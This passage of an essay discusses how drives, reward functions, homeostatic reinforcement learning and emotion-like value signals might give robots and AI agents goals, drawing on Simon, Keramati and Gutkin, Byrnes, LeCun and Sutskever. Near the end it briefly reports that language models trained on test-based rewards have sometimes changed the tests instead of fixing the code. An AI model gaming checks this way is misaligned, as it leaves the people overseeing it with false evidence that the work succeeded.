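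People gave those simulated flies a lot of help, though, by recording real insects for them to imitate and choosing what they should look for. The simulated flies also operate in simple surroundings with no predators. A living fly has to combine all its abilities for weeks without a designer, and decide from moment to moment which one to use. Eon's fly grooms when enough virtual dust lands on it and eats when it touches sugar. Its brain model has no hunger, so it would respond to sugar the same way however much it had already eaten.

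## Drives and emotion-like signals

A real fly that has just fed will ignore sugar that it would have walked towards an hour earlier. Something inside the fly tracks what it needs and changes its behaviour to match. A robot that looks after itself would need something similar. Researchers disagree about whether this is a detail that engineers could easily add or the main thing that AI lacks.

### Four kinds of signal

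Suppose a robot patrols an office building. It has to recharge its battery, avoid damage, and explore so that it knows its way around.

A drive is an internal signal that rises with a need. The robot's battery drive could be zero when the battery is full and grow as the battery empties. It makes recharging more urgent but contains no information about where the charger is.

A robot's reward function scores what happens to the robot. It might add points for charging, subtract points for a collision, and add a few points for entering a room for the first time.

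A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Suppose that docking at the charger earns 10 points, and that a reward counts for 0.9 as much if it comes one step later. All the estimates start at zero. Whenever the robot moves from a place with estimated value $V$ to a place with estimated value $V'$, the algorithm makes the change

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r + 0.9\,V' - V),$$

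where $r$ is the reward on that step and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The first time the robot docks, only the value of the doorway next to the charger rises. On later trips the corridor's value rises too, because it leads to a doorway that already has value. The estimates eventually settle at 10 for the doorway, 9 for the corridor and 8.1 for the lobby before it. The robot then gets useful feedback as soon as it turns into the corridor. The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error, and according to Asterisk, some dopamine neurons in the brain respond in much the same way.

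In functional terms, an emotion is a state that changes many settings at once. Whether a machine could feel anything is a separate question. If one of the robot's wheels slipped over the top of a staircase, a fear-like signal could stop the exploration, brake the motors, point the cameras at the edge and keep the robot moving slowly for the next few minutes.

### Simon's argument for interrupts

The AI programs of the 1960s had no drives or emotion-like signals. Most worked towards one goal, such as proving a theorem, until they reached it or stopped. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1963 that human thinking serves many motives at once and is closely tied to feelings, and that no existing or planned program worked this way. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, agreed, but thought programmers could fix this. His paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967)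 describes what they would have to add.

Simon observed that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so an organism with several needs has to take them in turn. The simplest arrangement is a queue, in which a drive adds a new goal and the organism gets to it after finishing the current one. This works only if no goal can occupy the organism forever. The organism should stop pursuing a goal when it has achieved it or done well enough, but also when time runs out, which Simon called impatience, or when several methods have failed, which he called discouragement.

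Needs also have to enter the queue early. An animal has to get hungry while it still has enough stored food to last through the search for more. If the robot's longest job takes an hour and finding a free charger can take another 40 minutes, the robot has to add recharging to the queue while it has at least an hour and 40 minutes of battery left.

Some needs can't wait in a queue. If a forklift is about to hit the robot, the robot can't finish mapping the third floor before it moves. Simon concluded that the system needs interrupts. A process must keep watching for urgent needs while the main program runs, and it must be able to suspend that program. A sudden event nearby, a bodily store that is running out, or a memory can trigger an interrupt. Each drive interrupts when it rises above a threshold, and drives with small stores behind them generally rise faster. A person can go for weeks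 without food but only minutes without air, so suffocation interrupts a conversation much sooner than hunger does.

Simon identified much of what people call emotion with this interrupt system. If he was right, emotional behaviour should become rarer with practice, and it often does. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk and watch the road at the same time. An interrupt can also do harm if it keeps stopping the response it triggered from being finished.

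A modern computer can run thousands of processes at once, so the premise about limited attention applies to it less well than to a person. But the robot has only one body, and it can't drive towards the charger and away from the forklift if both are in the same direction. More computing power would let it plan faster but wouldn't settle which need comes first.

But we already know how to build interrupts, too. Computers have had them since the 1950s, and many robot vacuum cleaners stop cleaning and return to their docks when the battery runs low. Simon's scheme leaves open how a machine should recognise an urgent situation that its designer never thought of.

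### Reward as a return to balance

If the robot gets 10 points for each docking, it may dock, back off a few centimetres and dock again. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offers a way to avoid this by linking reward to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

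Each of these quantities has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal level, and a current level $h_i$. The drive is a measure of the distance between them,

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $H$ is the list of current levels, and $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive grows. If an action changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the fall in the drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

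The simplest useful case has one need and squared distance ($n = 2$, $m = 1$). Suppose the set point for food is 100 and a meal provides ten units. For an animal at level 60, the meal is worth

$$(100-60)^2 - (100-70)^2 = 1600 - 900 = 700.$$

At level 90, the meal gives a reward of only $10^2 - 0^2 = 100$. At level 100, the reward is $-100$, because the animal overshoots its set point. The same meal can therefore be very rewarding, slightly rewarding or unpleasant. The robot also gains nothing by docking repeatedly, because it loses as much reward using up charge between dockings as it gains by recharging.

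Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it counts later rewards for less. The reason is simple algebra. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, so that the reward on that step is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last one, and everything in between cancels. An animal that starved for a week and then ate would get the same total as one that ate every day. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total over a long life is

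$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t.$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, so it gets the highest total by keeping the drive low throughout. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this as a reason animals prefer to get rewards sooner.

Squared distance doesn't capture how needs compete, because each need contributes separately to the sum. The theory requires $n > m > 1$ for that. Take $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. For an animal that is 40 units short of food and lacks nothing else, the meal is still worth 700. If the animal is also 50 units short of water, the meal is worth

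$$\sqrt{40^4 + 50^4} - \sqrt{30^4 + 50^4} \approx 2968 - 2657 = 311.$$

Thirst has cut the value of food by more than half, as it should in a very thirsty animal. In real animals, a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

With suitable settings, the model also reproduces several other findings:

- Rats work harder for larger portions, and harder when they are hungrier.
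- Animals tend to prefer a steady supply to a risky one with the same average. In the model, one large shortage costs more than many small ones.
- Alcohol injections lower an animal's body temperature. If a signal always comes before the injection, the drop nearly disappears over eight days, because the animal learns to warm itself in advance. When experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal.
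- Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that the brain estimates from taste how much a drink will help and computes the reward from the estimate. The same assumption explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy.

These successes are less impressive than they look in a list, because the settings $n$ and $m$ are adjustable and most of the simulated animals chose between two or three actions. A better test is to fit the model to one kind of data and compare it with another. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues did this in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023). They fitted the model to the choices of rats that were short of salt. The rats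 preferred table salt to a potassium salt, but liked a lithium salt as much as table salt because the two taste similar. The fitted model's prediction errors resembled the rats' dopamine responses, which rose when the rats lacked salt and fell as they got enough. Gutkin worked on both papers and the test involved a single need, so the theory would benefit from tests by other researchers on animals that have to balance several needs.

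The robot's need to avoid damage is harder to include, because an agent can't learn that a fall is fatal by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started with no knowledge, 30 units from its set point, and moved one unit at a time. It never got more than 40 units away in a million steps, because every small step outward brought a small punishment. Learning this way works when danger increases gradually, as with hunger or cold. But at the top of a staircase, the robot is unharmed until the step that destroys it, so it needs a built-in fear of edges or knowledge from somebody else.

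The need to explore has no obvious set point either. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines homeostatic rewards with deep networks, so a larger network can learn more complicated ways of staying fed. But enlarging the network doesn't give the robot a reason to explore an unfamiliar room.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Hunger is easier to measure than most of what people care about. A scientist who makes a foolish mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, although her genes contain nothing about colleagues or science. Evolution somehow attached shame to a concept that didn't exist when shame evolved. Steven Byrnes, whose view of the cortex as a nearly blank learner came up earlier, has a theory of how this works. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, has become its best-known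 advocate.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and makes plans, but produces hardly anything useful at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and supplies the rewards. It also does crude sensory processing of its own. For example, its superior colliculus can detect faces and sudden movements without the cortex.

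Byrnes connects the two with what he calls Thought Assessors, which are learned predictors. Marblestone explained them to Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, with a spider. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Something small and dark runs towards a child. The steering subsystem detects the movement and makes her flinch, which is also a punishment.
2. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Its job is to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
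3. After each flinch, or each false alarm, the predictor strengthens its connections to neurons that helped the prediction and weakens the others. The neurons that represent spiders turn out to be useful.
4. Later, somebody tells her that there is a spider on her back. The words activate the same spider neurons, the predictor responds, and the steering subsystem produces fear although she has seen nothing.

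The steering subsystem only has to react correctly to a few simple cases, and the predictor learns which concepts go with that reaction, so the steering subsystem needs no concept of a spider. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors, for laughing, crying, tasting salt and so on. A robot could have one that predicts when its bumper will soon register a collision. That predictor might learn to respond to the sight of a forklift or, if the robot understood language, to a warning about one.

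This would partly solve the problem in MIRI's diamond task, which is that nobody knows how to find the concept of diamond in a machine's learned model of the world. The output of a simple diamond detector could be used to train a predictor, which would then find the concept. But the predictor would learn whatever best predicts the detector's output, and that might include convincing fakes, much as saccharin tastes sweet to animals without being sugar.

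Some evidence supports parts of the theory. Researchers have found groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated mouse seek company. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own part of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many teaching signals. Asterisk also mentions a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which started with a simple built-in rule for noticing when one thing sets another in motion. The rule picked out hands, which then helped the model learn where people were looking.

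None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist. Marblestone says that the theory is far from validated in its details and that testing it properly would require large brain-mapping projects. Some scientists also reject its starting assumption that the cortex is blank at birth. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think that the cortex already has a lot of specialised structure by then. People who compare evolution to pretraining, a comparison that Zador's argument about genes encourages, also tend to assume that the cortex doesn't start blank.

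In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes points out that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would act at random forever if programmers set all its rewards to zero. More compute would never give it a purpose. He expects the source code of a future brain-like AI to have a place for the reward function, and says nobody knows what to put there to make the AI care about people.

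Marblestone suspects that reward functions are the main thing AI researchers have neglected. Researchers have made great progress on how to connect a network and adjust its parameters, but they usually train it with a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next word. He thinks evolution produced the equivalent of a long program that determines what different parts of the brain learn at different ages. This could explain why children learn so much from so little data.

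Marblestone calls this a hunch, and the success of language models is the best evidence against it. With enough text, one simple training signal taught them grammar, arithmetic and programming, without a separate signal for each. Marblestone can reply that people wrote the text, so their curiosity and interests already determined what is in it. This seems right, and it suggests that special rewards matter most where no such text exists, as with the food-seeking robot.

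Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers language models a dead end, also wants to build in the basic motives. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine with a two-part cost module. The first part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by design and measures something like discomfort, for example from a low battery or a damaging force. The second part, a trainable critic, predicts the intrinsic cost of future situations. The machine uses its world model to predict where several possible series of actions would lead, then chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

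LeCun's intrinsic cost plays the same role as Byrnes's steering subsystem, and his critic is a value function with the sign reversed. The main difference is that Byrnes's model has many predictors for many reactions, while LeCun's critic combines everything into one number. LeCun expects such machines to have something like emotions, because the critic would anticipate good and bad outcomes. His paper describes a plan and gives no results from a complete machine.

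### Emotions as a value function

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that the closest thing to emotions in machine learning is "some kind of a value function thing". When developers train a language model to reason, the model may take thousands of steps before anyone can score its answer. A value function could signal much sooner that the model is on the wrong track, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without finishing the game. He thinks evolution hardcoded some of the emotions that shape people's value functions, and that this lets a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every turn.

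Sutskever illustrated the idea with a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man was articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, but the case closely resembles that of EVR, a patient Antonio Damasio studied. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes how EVR kept his basic intellectual abilities after damage to the lower front of his brain, yet could spend hours deciding where to eat, discussing each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

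EVR's trouble choosing a restaurant makes sense if emotion helps people stop deliberating. A purely logical comparison of restaurants has no natural end, because there is always another detail to consider. Simon would say that EVR lacked the impatience to stop comparing.

The story is weak evidence, though, because a single patient can't settle two questions raised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical commentary: whether the man lost all emotion or only some of it, and whether the damage might also have impaired his thinking directly.

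Damasio's group had better evidence from a card game. Players choose from four decks, two of which offer big wins but bigger losses. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks and to sweat slightly before choosing from them, apparently before they could say what was wrong. Patients with damage like EVR's kept choosing the bad decks and didn't sweat beforehand. The researchers concluded that bodily signals had guided the healthy players before they knew which decks were good.

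Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game and asked the players much more specific questions. They found that players knew enough to choose well far earlier than Damasio's group had reported, so the good choices didn't require an unconscious bodily signal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied correctly that the new study had tested no patients and measured no sweating. The patients' poor choices still need an explanation, but Maia and McClelland had removed the most striking part of the evidence, that players' bodies seemed to react to bad choices before the players knew they were bad.

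Sutskever and his critic also disagree about whether emotions are simple. Sutskever thinks they may be simple enough for people to map out, and that this is why they remain useful in a world so different from the one they evolved in. He gives hunger as an example of their limits, because it guides people badly when food is plentiful. The critic says that emotions only look simple to people who haven't studied them, and that nobody can cleanly separate feeling from thinking. Under Byrnes's theory, they could both be right. The innate signals may be fairly simple, while the concepts people learn to attach to them over a lifetime can be complicated, such as grief or professional envy.

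Sutskever said that anything value functions make possible is also possible without them, "just more slowly". If he's right, an emotion-like value function saves compute but adds no new ability, and a large enough computer could do without one. This holds only where an agent can fail without serious harm and try again, which the office robot can't do when learning about staircases. The argument also doesn't apply to the reward function, because a value function can only estimate rewards that something else supplies.

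### Searching for a reward function

A computer might find a good reward function if nobody knows how to write one. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman tried this with simulated creatures in a world of plants, trees and predators. Each creature had two small neural networks, one that chose its actions and changed through learning, and another that rated how good its situation was and stayed fixed during its life. Whenever the second network rated the situation higher than before, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done. Its offspring inherited both networks with small random changes.

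Creatures that happened to be born with a liking for food learned to find it, without being told it was good for them, and left more offspring. Populations with both learning and evolution usually survived longest, and those with evolution alone did much worse. In one long run, natural selection at first mainly preserved the genes for judging food correctly. Later it preserved the genes for approaching food directly, and the drive partly turned into an instinct as creatures were increasingly born with a skill their ancestors had to learn.

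Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made the search more precise in their 2009 paper *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguish fitness, which measures how well an agent did over its whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from along the way. The best reward function $r^*$ is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{worlds}}\big[\text{fitness of an agent that learns from } r\big].$$

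To find it, a program tries many reward functions, lets an agent live and learn with each one, and compares the results.

In one experiment, the agent had to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escaped. Only eating counted towards fitness. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, and an agent rewarded only for eating learned nothing useful in that time. The best reward functions also gave some reward for opening boxes, so the agent practised a skill that had no immediate benefit and could use it when the food arrived. An observer would probably have said it was playing. In another experiment, only eating counted, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The search found that the agent did best when it was also rewarded for not being thirsty.

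This is useful evidence for Marblestone. With the same learning algorithm, amount of practice and world, a different reward function produced a more successful agent. It also suggests that designers could give the robot a reason to explore without working out how much to reward curiosity, because a search can find the amount that keeps robots going longest.

Does such a search turn the problem back into one of compute? To some extent it does. The cost is the number of reward functions tried times the cost of a lifetime of learning with each. A rat has about 200 million neurons, roughly one for every 430 in a human brain. If its brain needs proportionally less than Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a two-year life takes about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and a search through a million reward functions takes

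$$10^{6} \times 1.5 \times 10^{20} = 1.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP},$$

less than a third of what xAI used to train Grok 4. With thirty-year human lives of $10^{24}$ FLOP each, the same search would take $10^{30}$ FLOP, or about two years on all the AI chips in the world.

These estimates leave out the simulated world, which could take more computing power than the brains. They also assume that a million candidates are enough. Twenty yes-or-no choices about what to reward give about a million combinations, and a hundred give about $10^{30}$, so the search would have to improve good candidates step by step instead of trying every combination.

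Prior knowledge can greatly shorten the search for good reward functions. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities used GPT-4 to code reward functions for simulated robots. Their system, Eureka, trained a robot with each version and fed the results back to GPT-4 for revision. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. GPT-4's training data included enough code and physics for it to start with sensible guesses, which evolution couldn't do.

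No amount of compute removes the need for a measure of fitness, however. Eureka needed a score for each task, and Singh and his co-authors chose eating as their measure. Fitness is easy to measure for the food-seeking robot, since the designer can count the days it runs undamaged. For a machine meant to be generally intelligent or kind to people, defining fitness is about as hard as writing the reward function. The search also needs an algorithm that learns well within one lifetime, because otherwise it will only find reward functions that suit a bad learner.

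### Agents without hunger

Language models offer a simpler objection to this whole approach, because they can carry out long tasks without hunger or fear. A programming agent can work for hours on a task that a user described in a paragraph. It makes a plan, tries something else when a test fails, and reports when it has finished. METR has measured how quickly such agents have moved on to longer tasks.

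Agents built on language models have some of what Simon asked for. An agent can keep a list of pending goals, and the program that runs it usually limits the number of steps, which serves the same purpose as impatience. The user can interrupt it at any time. Programmers added these features as ordinary software, without imitating an animal. Language models also learn about many dangers from human text, so an agent that controls a robot could avoid staircases without ever having fallen down one.

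ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out a goal that nobody has stated. In 2025 a sceptic could still say that the user does this hard part by stating the goal. The test consists of small games on a grid, and the player isn't told what the objects do, which moves matter or how to win. The player has to try things, guess the goal from what changes, and then reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games.

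GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 percent, mentioned earlier, came from a test with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test, shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses this harness for every company's models. On the same day in September 2026, it also tested Astra with a second harness, and Astra scored 99.9 percent. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text and images it can take into account at once.

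The gap is probably due to memory. A long game produces more material than a model can use well, so some earlier moves have to be summarised or dropped. If an important observation from an early level is lost, the model may have to rediscover the same rule. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies. The higher score suggests that the same model does much better when it has a good way to keep track of what it has seen, though part of that improvement comes from the harness.

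If even the lower score reflects real discovery of goals rather than familiarity with similar games, a system can work out what to aim for in an unfamiliar environment without hunger or fear. The scores don't show how much of that ability came from compute and how much from better training methods.

Richard Sutton objected in his September 2025 interview with Patel that language models have no goals of their own. He accepts McCarthy's definition, which ties intelligence to achieving goals, so he doesn't consider a system without a goal intelligent. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction isn't an attempt to change anything in the world. In his view, a real goal is a reward that the agent gets from the world, and without one there is no right or wrong action for the agent to learn from.

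This describes the first stage of a language model's training better than the later ones, in which developers now also reward models for passing tests. Models trained this way have sometimes changed the tests instead of fixing the code, which looks a lot like pursuing the score. Sutton could answer that this learning stops before anyone uses the model.

A goal can be an agent's own even if something else put it there. Animals don't choose to feel hunger, just as models don't choose the rewards their developers set. The goal belongs to the agent if it persists and makes the agent act without being asked.

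Working out a goal, being given one and having one are different. The office robot works out a goal if it enters an unfamiliar building and figures out that the green socket on the wall is a charger it should use. It is given a goal if its owner tells it to stay charged. It has a goal if, for as long as it operates, it heads for a charger whenever its battery runs low, without being asked.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out a goal. The player still needs a reason to try to win, and that comes from somebody starting the test and asking it to play. When the games are over, it does nothing. In most work with programming agents, people also supply the goal. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Byrnes says that today's language models are nowhere near able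 to do this, because people have to keep assigning tasks and getting the project back on track. Groups of people manage such projects without an outside intelligence directing them.

His example tests much more than motivation, since a company founder also needs to be reliable for years and learn on the job. A standing instruction might supply the motivation fairly easily. An engineer could write a program that runs a robot's language model every minute, gives it the battery level and camera images, and asks what the robot should do to stay charged, undamaged and well informed about the building. The robot would then act without further requests, and by the test above it would have goals.

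Simple goals are easy to give a machine. A robot vacuum cleaner has one, though it understands almost nothing. But an animal's drives also determine what it learns. A rat that finds food behind a door becomes more likely to open doors, while a robot following a standing instruction can only write a note about what it found. For experience to change its skills, the robot would need continual learning and a reward function that still gives sensible scores after years of situations its designers never saw.
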